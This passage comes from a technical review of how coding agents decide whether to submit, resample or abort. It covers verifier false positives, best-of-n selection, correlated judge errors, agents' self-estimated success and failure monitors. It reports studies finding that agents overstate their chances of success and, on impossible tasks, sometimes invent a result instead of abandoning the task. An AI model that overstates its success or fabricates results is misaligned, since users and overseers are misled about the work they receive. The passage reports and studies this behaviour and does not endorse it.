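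They explain this by noting that most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between. Rejections therefore make later acceptances less trustworthy, as in the earlier example with impossible tasks. They give a simplified version using figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. These figures are enough to calculate the probability that a program accepted after a run of rejections is correct.

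| First program to pass | Chance that the problem is easy, before this attempt | Chance that the accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |
| Fourth | 0.5% | 38% |
| Much later | Near 0% | 37% |

At $L = 1$, the cutoff for submitting is 50%, so the agent should stop after two attempts. At $L = 2$ or $L = 4$ it should make one attempt, and at $L = 8$ none. If $L$ is below about 0.6, even answers accepted after many attempts are worth submitting, so the agent has no reason to limit its attempts. Going from one attempt to an unlimited number raises correct submissions from 56% of problems to 72%, and wrong ones from 11% to 28%. A benchmark that ignores wrong submissions would show only the increase in correct ones.

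The optimal number of attempts isn't low for every model. The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for others, including the Code Llama family. For the models with the slower rise, many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Submitting the highest score

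Many selectors give each candidate a score instead of a verdict, and the agent submits the candidate with the highest one. Suppose that the 100 patches from the earlier example, with success rates of 80%, 46% and 10% in groups of 25, 35 and 40, were all attempts at one task, so that $p$ is 0.4. Iyengar's formula for this case, with ties broken at random, is

$$P_n = \sum_b \left(R_b^{\,n} - R_{b-1}^{\,n}\right) q_b,$$

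where $q_b$ is the success rate in group $b$, $R_b$ is the share of candidates in that group or a lower one, and $R$ is zero below the bottom group. The bracket is the chance that the best of the $n$ candidates falls in group $b$. With many candidates, at least one almost certainly lands in the top group, so the success rate approaches that group's 80%. The accuracy of the lower groups no longer matters.

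Two other scores for the same patches show how much best-of-n selection depends on the top-scored patches. One is a pass/fail check that accepts 35 of the 40 correct patches and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. The other is the original three-level score, except that one wrong patch from the top group is scored above all the others. All three scores have an AUROC of 0.81.

| Candidates | Three-level score | Pass/fail check | Three-level score with one overrated patch |
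|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| 10 | 78% | 70% | 73% |
| 100 | 80% | 70% | 31% |
| No limit | 80% | 70% | 0% |

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result behind this pattern. With two candidates, the success rate is $p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times \text{AUROC}$, where $p$ is the chance that a candidate is correct, so scores with equal AUROC do equally well. With many candidates, the success rate depends only on the ratio of correct to wrong candidates at the highest scores. Results for small $n$ alone therefore cannot predict the result for large $n$. In the paper's experiments with language models as judges, different judges gave almost identical success rates on one mathematics question with up to three candidates, but the rates diverged with more.

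They also prove that adding candidates can lower the success rate only if some higher scores are less reliable than lower ones, as with the overrated patch. A large enough record of past outcomes would reveal this fault, and the agent could then rank the groups by their measured success rates. But a fault that affects one candidate in a hundred is easy to miss in a small record, and it largely determines the result once the agent draws a hundred candidates.

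Iyengar had the same difficulty when forecasting the success of top-score selection on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast was 5 points too high when it used the measured distribution of high scores, and 7 points too low when it used a smooth bell curve instead. The better kind of selector also varies by benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, choosing the top score from a combination of many judges and reward models beat selection by accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by the combined score did worse than using a single judge's verdict.

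Voting also scores each candidate, by counting the candidates that give the same answer. This can fail when a task has several correct answers. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, give an example in which 60% of attempts are correct but divide evenly among four answers, while the other 40% all make the same mistake. The mistake wins with 40% against 15% for each correct answer, and more attempts make this result more likely. They also found that, on questions about cause and effect, an invalid answer was the sole most common one in 226 of the 576 sets of attempts that contained at least one valid answer. Correct patches for one issue can also differ in their text, so a vote among patches needs some way to recognise those that do the same thing.

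### Why more judges may not help

An agent might try to lower the FPR by asking several judge models about each candidate and following the majority. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. Iyengar's analysis drops that assumption and gives each candidate its own probability of convincing a judge. Adding judges makes the more probable verdict more likely to win the vote, so a wrong candidate that convinces three judges in four will almost certainly be accepted by a large panel.

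Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the chances that a majority of $k$ judges accepts a correct and a wrong candidate. The ceiling is then $pT_k/(pT_k + (1-p)F_k)$, and consulting $k$ judges instead of one lowers it exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Voting lowers the ceiling only if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar gives an example with $p = 0.4$. Of the wrong candidates, 60% have a 75% chance of convincing any given judge, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. Of the correct candidates, 90% convince every judge and 10% convince none. The ceiling is 56% with one judge, 54% with three, and 50% with a very large panel.

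A large panel can raise the ceiling even when it accepts more wrong candidates than a single judge does. If a judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting each correct candidate, a large panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Both outcomes occur in real data. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight judge models on answers to MATH-500 and GPQA, drawing a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.05) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers (a factor of 1.03). The ceiling dropped on 61% of the problems. But the losses were small, and the average ceiling and the success rate barely changed, so the extra calls mainly wasted money. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

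On GPQA, using nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling for 86% of the questions. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel adds. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth about

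$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

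These sentence pairs differ greatly from software patches, but judges share errors on other material too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that one judging model made on a medical benchmark. Three language models repeated the mistake in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. An agent that uses another copy of its own model as a judge is therefore using the one most likely to share its mistakes.

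### Planning from a pilot

An agent's developer has to decide which models to sample from, how many candidates to draw and how strictly to check them, and the best combination depends on the setting. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, bases these choices on a pilot, which is a set of tasks with several attempts each and known outcomes. It estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks and how often the check is wrong. It then predicts the success rate of every plan that fits the budget and selects the plan with the highest rate.

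Iyengar fitted the planner to recorded attempts at half of the tasks, then measured how many percentage points its choices on the other half fell short of the best plan in hindsight. Some version of the planner fell only 0.02 to 0.8 points short in every setting, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

| Fixed rule | Setting | Loss from the rule | Loss from the planner |
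|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | MATH, simulated check | 12.35 | 0.54 |
| Divide the budget evenly among models | MATH, simulated check | 16.73 | 0.54 |
| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | MATH, simulated check | 19.81 | 0.54 |
| Ask one judge about each candidate | GPQA | 2.58 | 0.02 |
| Ask nine judges about each candidate | GPQA | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| Accept patches that score above 0.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.62 | 0.33 |
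| Submit a random patch | SWE-bench Verified | 3.58 | 0.33 |

The 12-point loss exaggerates the first rule's weakness, because at the smallest budgets a single attempt by the strongest model exceeds the whole budget and the rule submits nothing. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems with real tests, the rule lost only 0.94 points and the planner lost 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

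The SWE-bench result is the most relevant to coding agents. Iyengar used 22 recorded runs of one agent on each of 492 issues, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. When the agent had only one patch, withholding it if it scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the benchmark gives no credit for withholding a patch. The planner left a single patch unchecked, applied a lenient threshold to two patches and a stricter one to four or more. But on these runs, with two or more patches, submitting the one with the highest score did better than every threshold, and this simple rule was not among the planner's options.

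The planner also works well only if it models errors in enough detail. A version that gave the patch judge the same error rates on every issue lost 2.36 points on SWE-bench, only slightly fewer than the fixed threshold did, because the judge was more lenient on easy issues. Assuming all errors are independent raised the loss on MATH from 0.54 to 1.69 points. For example, the predicted gain from adding a second model was 5 points under this assumption, but the actual gain was 1.6 because both models failed on many of the same problems.

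On CodeContests, Iyengar also simulated a policy that stops work on a task at the first accepted candidate. It matched the fixed plan's success rate while using 5–25% less of the budget, and using the remaining budget on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a point. These results all assume that a wrong submission is no worse than an abort. A developer who sets $L$ above zero could use the same estimates, but would have to maximise the number of correct submissions minus $L$ times the number of wrong ones.

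### Calibrated scores that cannot choose

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no basis for choosing between its answers, like the agent that gave every patch a score of 40%. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two questions. A model makes two guesses at the first, one of them right, and gives each a confidence of 1/2. It makes three guesses at the second, one of them right, and gives each a confidence of 1/3. The model is perfectly calibrated, because half of the guesses rated 1/2 and a third of those rated 1/3 are correct. But all the guesses at each question have the same rating, so an agent that submits the highest-rated one has to pick at random.

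Pooled over both questions, the ratings still appear to carry some information about the guesses. A check that accepts guesses rated above 0.4 accepts one of the two correct guesses and one of the three wrong ones, so its TPR is 1/2 and its FPR is 1/3. But it accepts every guess on the first question and none on the second. Its TPR and FPR are therefore equal within each question, so it can't raise the agent's success on either, however many guesses the agent makes. An agent designer who puts the pooled rates into the success formula will wrongly expect best-of-n to improve the agent's success.

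Wu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence by rewarding it with $2cv - c^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. The reward favours telling attempts apart, because rating a right guess 1 and a wrong guess 0 gives a higher total reward than rating both 1/2. But if the model can detect only how hard a question is, the expected reward is highest when every guess at that question gets the same calibrated rating. In their experiments, choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence did somewhat better than a majority vote, so the trained model's confidence reflected more than difficulty.

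## Experiments that ask agents how likely they are to succeed

The rules for submitting and resampling need a probability that a patch is correct, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent. Predicting success is harder for an agent than for a model answering a factual question, because the agent's success also depends on how files, tests and tools respond to its actions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a language model's training may not teach it to predict those responses.

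### Stated confidence and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task once. A second agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not edit them or run code.

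Before the run, this second agent saw only the issue and the repository. After the run, it also saw the finished patch, and the researchers tried two prompts. One asked how likely the patch was to be correct, and the other told the agent to search for bugs and missed cases before giving its estimate. The next table compares the average estimates with the share of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the run | Estimate after the run | Estimate after a bug search |
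|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate is at least 20 points too high. The estimates also barely ranked successes above failures. If they had ranked them well, the overestimation alone would matter little. The AUROCs are listed below, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

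| Model | Before the run | After the run | After a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of the seven intervals lies entirely above 0.5. For all three models, the agent that had not seen a patch ranked the tasks slightly better than the one that reviewed the patch under the ordinary prompt. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For example, before trying to expose a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success, because it would have to know the exact name of an option in another project's code. After seeing a tidy but incorrect patch, it gave 82%. The explanation is reasonable, but none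 of the differences is statistically significant, and all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

These AUROCs are pooled, with one run per model and task, so they cannot measure whether an agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An estimate made before the run can reflect only what the agent knows about the task.

Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a small test with 25 patches per pairing, GPT's average estimate of the chance of success was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and these were also correct more often in the main experiment. Both models' estimates were far too high for every set of patches.

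In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the same two faults on much shorter problems. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks, with hidden reasoning switched off so that the models could not solve a problem before forecasting the result. Every model was overconfident, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at forecasting, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence shrank and ranking appeared to improve as the models became more capable.

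Later evidence is more limited. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that, on average, agents overestimated their scores on long, specialised tasks. More reasoning had almost no effect on the error, while more information about the task reduced it.

That result concerns the average error in a predicted score, not how well agents rank their successes above their failures. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but asked them to forecast how long a task would take them, not whether they would succeed. The models mostly overestimated the time. The evidence that agents rank their successes and failures poorly still comes from models from 2025 and early 2026.

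### Lower estimates and better ones

The bug-finding prompt lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. It also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. ECE is calculated by grouping estimates of similar size and averaging the gap between each group's estimated and actual success rates. The longer search cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

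An overconfident agent becomes better calibrated just by lowering all its estimates equally, so Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the estimates fell for correct patches and for wrong ones.

| Model | Drop on correct patches | Drop on wrong patches | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
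| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

GPT only became more pessimistic, but for Gemini and Claude the search for bugs seems to have uncovered real faults. In one task, a library catalogue had to return an extra identifier, and the patch added the new field to the list of fields to fetch. The patch was wrong, but the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the result, and gave it 25%. The difference between the two drops is not statistically significant for either Gemini (p = 0.18) or Claude (p = 0.09), so the evidence that the search found real faults rests partly on examples like this one.

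For GPT, a standard statistical correction did better than the bug search. Platt scaling replaces a stated confidence $s$ with

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two numbers that best fit a record of past outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary estimates, it reduced the ECE to 0.01. That figure is probably flattering. With 100 outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated score would usually show an error of a few hundredths, so the researchers may have fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks.

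Platt scaling cannot improve the ranking, because a patch with a higher $s$ also gets a higher $q$ whenever $A$ is positive. When the original estimates carry little information, the best-fitting $A$ is close to zero and every patch gets a probability near the average success rate, which is 35% for GPT. If the penalty for a wrong submission is half the reward for a correct one ($L = 0.5$), the cutoff is 33%, so the agent submits nearly everything. At $L = 1$ the cutoff is 50%, and it submits almost nothing.

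Combining estimates can also improve ranking while making calibration worse. Taking the higher of GPT's estimates before and after the run gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method for that model, but also the worst ECE, at 0.44. Taking the lower of the two gave an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.32. The ranking advantage may not be real, since it was measured on only 100 tasks. If it is, a developer with a record of past outcomes would do better to use the higher estimate and recalibrate it against that record.

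Agreement between models was also a poor sign that their predictions were correct. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models predicted the same outcome before the runs on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

### What a 70% threshold would deliver

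Suppose a developer accepts whatever an agent rates at 0.7 or above. Kaddour and colleagues report that, across all models and methods, 62% of estimates on failing tasks reached that level. They do not calculate the resulting precision, but their figures imply a rough upper limit on it.

The three models together solved 84 of 300 tasks, or 28%, and failed on 216. A threshold that lets through 62% of the failures accepts about 134 wrong patches. Even if it also accepts all 84 correct ones, precision is at most

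$$\frac{0.28}{0.28 + 0.62 \times 0.72} \approx 39\%.$$

Actual recall would be lower, which would also lower precision. If correct patches passed the threshold only as often as wrong ones, precision would be 28%, the same as if every patch were submitted.

A user who trusted the 70% figure would accept such patches for any loss from a mistake, $L$, up to 2.3. At a precision of 39%, accepting them all is worthwhile only if $L$ is below about 0.63.

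This calculation pools three models, several prompts and estimates made before a patch existed, so it doesn't describe any single system. A threshold set for one model might do better. The limit also depends on the prompt. When the ordinary reviewer judged finished patches, 72% of its estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher, which lowers the limit to 35%. With the bug-finding prompt, the share was 45% and the limit is 46%. Raising the threshold may not help, because Gemini's estimates near 100% were right only about a fifth of the time.

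### Confidence during a run

An agent that could detect failure partway through a run could stop early. Kaddour and colleagues also showed the second agent each run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and asked for a new estimate each time.

| Model | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
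| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, whether or not the run succeeded. The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell further on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points), so a rule that aborted after a large drop would have been slightly more likely to end a successful run than a failed one. Gemini ranked its runs more accurately after the first checkpoint, but it had only 22 successes, too few to rule out chance.

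The falling averages can give a false impression of learning. Claude's average estimate fell below its true success rate of 27% between the halfway and three-quarter points. Its calibration therefore looked best at the halfway point, although its ranking was close to chance by then.

Confidence mostly rose in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, which asked agents to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 70 calls per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their estimates got better at separating those tasks from the ones they failed. Then their confidence slowly rose on the failing tasks too, and the AUROC, which measures this separation,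 dropped below its starting value.

The two studies differ in models, benchmark and who makes the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues gave a fresh agent a transcript and told it to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent that was doing the work. Any of these differences could explain the opposite trends. In both experiments, a change in confidence over time was a poor predictor of how the run would end.

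In the second study, four of the ten models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting than after their first tool call. Several Sonnet models also recovered much of their lost ranking ability when the researchers asked them to reflect on the submitted answer. Models with built-in reasoning were no better at ranking than the others and no less overconfident.

### Aborting when the agent calls a task impossible

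Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked whether an agent can still finish within its budget, a question closer to the abort decision. They recorded each agent's complete run without a limit. Then they showed the same model the run up to each successive turn, with a tally of the budget used so far. The model had to predict a range for how much more it would use or answer "impossible".

The researchers tested five models in four settings: SWE-bench, questions that require several searches, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a simulated warehouse business. They then worked out what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model answered "impossible". They measured the computation saved in tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

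| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |

The rule lowered the models' overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model that succeeds half the time would lose about 8% of its successes if its rate fell by 4.2 points.

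The last column, which Lin and colleagues call the false-abort rate, is the share of individual estimates that were wrongly "impossible", not the share of successful runs lost. One such estimate is enough to end a run, so the risk of losing a good run grows with each check. If errors were independent, a 3% false-alarm rate would end 26% of good runs within ten checks. The measured losses were far smaller, so the false alarms must have clustered in a few runs.

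The savings seem surprising because the same study found that models detect failure late. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A nearly exhausted budget is also easier to detect than a wrong patch, because the model can read how much of the budget it has used.

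The choice of settings may partly explain why the two results differ. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on the search questions, where runs were short. A warehouse run has no natural success or failure, so the researchers set cash targets and resource limits so that half the runs would miss them. An agent can notice that such a target is out of reach without noticing a mistake in its own work.

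On SWE-bench alone, the models' warnings of failure were unreliable. Lin and colleagues scored them with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, treating failure as the positive class. Gemini scored 52%, Opus 49%, Qwen 33%, Sonnet 23% and GPT 21%. The token savings also exclude the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn, because the researchers chose to keep estimation separate from the work itself.

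Extra training raised a small model's accuracy from about 25% to 90% when it classified Sokoban runs as feasible or impossible, but similar training on SWE-bench reached only 29%. Other experiments train a separate monitor to predict failure.

### Whether confidence guides decisions

A stated probability is useful to an agent only if it affects what the agent does. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering a model a series of nine coding contracts, each of which earned it a dollar if it succeeded and lost it a dollar if it failed. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it had accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share $a$ of the solvable tasks and a share $b$ of the others, its expected profit per contract is $(a-b)/2$ dollars. A model that accepts every contract therefore expects to break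 even, while one that accepts all the solvable tasks and no others earns an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profit rose. Its AUROC had not improved, so the gain came from a stricter threshold, not from better judgement of individual tasks. All the models' choices were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given the probabilities they stated and some aversion to risk. The models still earned less than they could have, because those probabilities were too high.

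Consistency does not prove that confidence causes the decision, since something else could cause both. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for causation in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity can be inspected, they averaged that activity over 25 confident answers and over 25 unconfident ones. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions.

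The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without the intervention. Pushing the model towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%. The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This is good evidence that confidence drives abstention, at least for this model on short factual questions.

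The model still did not judge its answers well. Between the two extremes, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from about 50% to 20%, while precision rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. An agent that acts on its confidence can therefore discard most of its correct answers and gain little precision.

Models also don't apply a stated threshold literally. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of just 46%. With the same instructions, Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instructions with Gemma. With 13 of them, it abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

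In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to commit to each answer or abstain. On average, over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

Some gap is expected, because a model that decides by applying a threshold to its confidence will make decisions that closely match that confidence, even if the confidence is a noisy estimate of the truth. Kumaran therefore removed from the rating whatever it shared with the probabilities the model had assigned to the answer options. In models without built-in reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The overall gap also appeared in four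 reasoning models. A high rating thus partly reflects a readiness to submit, and agreement between an agent's rating and its decision is weak evidence that either is right.

The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models rate their finished answers on seven scales, including confidence, effort and ability. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On hard tasks, the best scale for each model beat confidence by 7 to 9 points of AUROC on average. Choosing the best scale after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but effort beat confidence often enough to suggest that "how confident are you?" is not the best question. The models rated single answers, so the result may not carry over to long agent runs.

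Agents can also identify a problem and carry on regardless. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered terminal tasks so that no honest solution existed, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had existed. A GPT-5.5 agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also avoided inventing a result, abandoned the task on its own and gave the right reason in only 26. Asking the agent only whether the task was possible would have missed more than half of the failures to act properly.

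Chen and colleagues then searched for better prompts and control software around the same model, rewarding only correct abstention. On the terminal tasks used for the search, the rate of fully correct responses rose from 45% to 94%. In a similar search on customer-service tasks, the gain did not carry over to new cases. The selected version correctly abstained on 8 of 32 impossible tasks, the same as before, and completed only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19.

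## Experiments that stop runs predicted to fail

Agents judge their own runs poorly, so several research groups have built failure monitors, separate programs that watch a run and abort it if it resembles earlier runs that failed.

To build a monitor, researchers collect finished runs and label each one as a success or a failure, usually with the hidden tests. They train a classifier to predict that label from only part of the run, so that it can give any unfinished run a failure score. They then score successful runs that they kept out of the training data, and choose a threshold that only a small share of those runs, such as 5%, exceed. In use, the monitor aborts any run whose score exceeds the threshold.

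The threshold comes only from successful runs, so the false-abort rate stays the same if the agent starts failing more often, as long as its successful runs still look like those in the sample.

### Errors over repeated checks

Most monitors score a run every few steps, so false alarms can add up, as they can with the agents' own verdicts of "impossible". If each check wrongly stops a share $e$ of the runs that reach it and would have succeeded, and the errors are independent, then $k$ checks stop a share $1-(1-e)^k$ of all the runs that would have succeeded.

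| Successes stopped per check | After 5 checks | After 10 checks | After 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

If ten independent checks are to stop only 5% of successful runs in total, each can stop only 0.5%. In practice, different checks usually stop some of the same successful runs, which lowers the total by an unknown amount. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they would stop the same runs, but only 96% if they would stop different ones.

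One remedy is to set the threshold on whole runs. The researchers record the highest failure score at any check in each held-out successful run, then choose a threshold that only 5% of these maximums exceed. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) prove in *E-valuator* that a slightly stricter version keeps the false-abort rate below its target with high probability, provided new runs resemble the old ones.

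They also tested what happens without this step. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a judge model estimated a run's chance of success after each of the agent's steps. Aborting whenever the estimate fell below 40% was supposed to stop at most 40% of successful runs, but it stopped 60%. Calibrating the estimates did not reliably fix this, because the share of successful runs stopped depends on how many of them score below the threshold at any point.

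A threshold on maximums can miss many failures, because one bad moment in a good run is enough to push it up. On HotpotQA it stopped only 12% of successes but also only 36% of failures. Sadhuka and colleagues did better by using the whole history of scores $s_1,\dots,s_t$ in the ratio

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)},$$

which measures how much more typical the history is of failing runs than of successful ones. In a run that will succeed, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1 and, on average, neither grows nor shrinks. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$, however long the game lasts. For a false-abort rate of 5%, the monitor can therefore abort when the ratio reaches 20, without any correction for the number of checks.

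The inequality requires the exact ratio, which researchers can only estimate, so Sadhuka and colleagues used the maximums of the estimated ratio to set their threshold. With a target of 40%, this threshold stopped 31% of successes and 78% of failures on HotpotQA. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that a threshold set this way can also catch more failures than a threshold of $1/\alpha$, but its guarantee can fail if the sample used to set it is unrepresentative by chance.

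*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar betting method to coding agents. Its monitor gathers evidence from simple rules, which can combine events such as a repeated action and a failed tool call. With a small model on SWE-bench Lite, the monitor saved 34% of tokens. The success rate was 18.3% across all runs and 21.6% among the runs it did not stop. Its false-abort rate, the share of would-be successes it stopped, was 13.6%. These percentages fit a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 3 of 22 successes. With so few successes, the true false-abort rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

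### Probes on the agent's activations

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token it processes. Ruan and colleagues trained logistic regressions, called probes, to predict from these activations whether a run will fail. A probe uses the activations of one layer at the last token of the agent's action. Each of the first six rounds has its own probe and its own gate, where the monitor can abort the run.

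The user chooses one recall target for the whole run, such as keeping 95% of the runs that would succeed. The method divides the permitted losses among the gates as follows:

1. Each gate gets a minimum survival rate for successful runs, chosen from six values between 85% and 100%. A value of 100% switches the gate off.
2. The gate's threshold is the lowest one for which the researchers can be 95% confident that successful runs survive at the required rate.
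3. The researchers simulate all 46,656 combinations of minimums on a separate set of runs. They keep those whose overall recall is at least two percentage points above the target, and choose the one that saves the most tokens.
4. If no combination qualifies, the monitor aborts nothing.

The experiments used TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters made 800 runs each in both environments. The next table shows the share of generated tokens that the monitor saved at each recall target.

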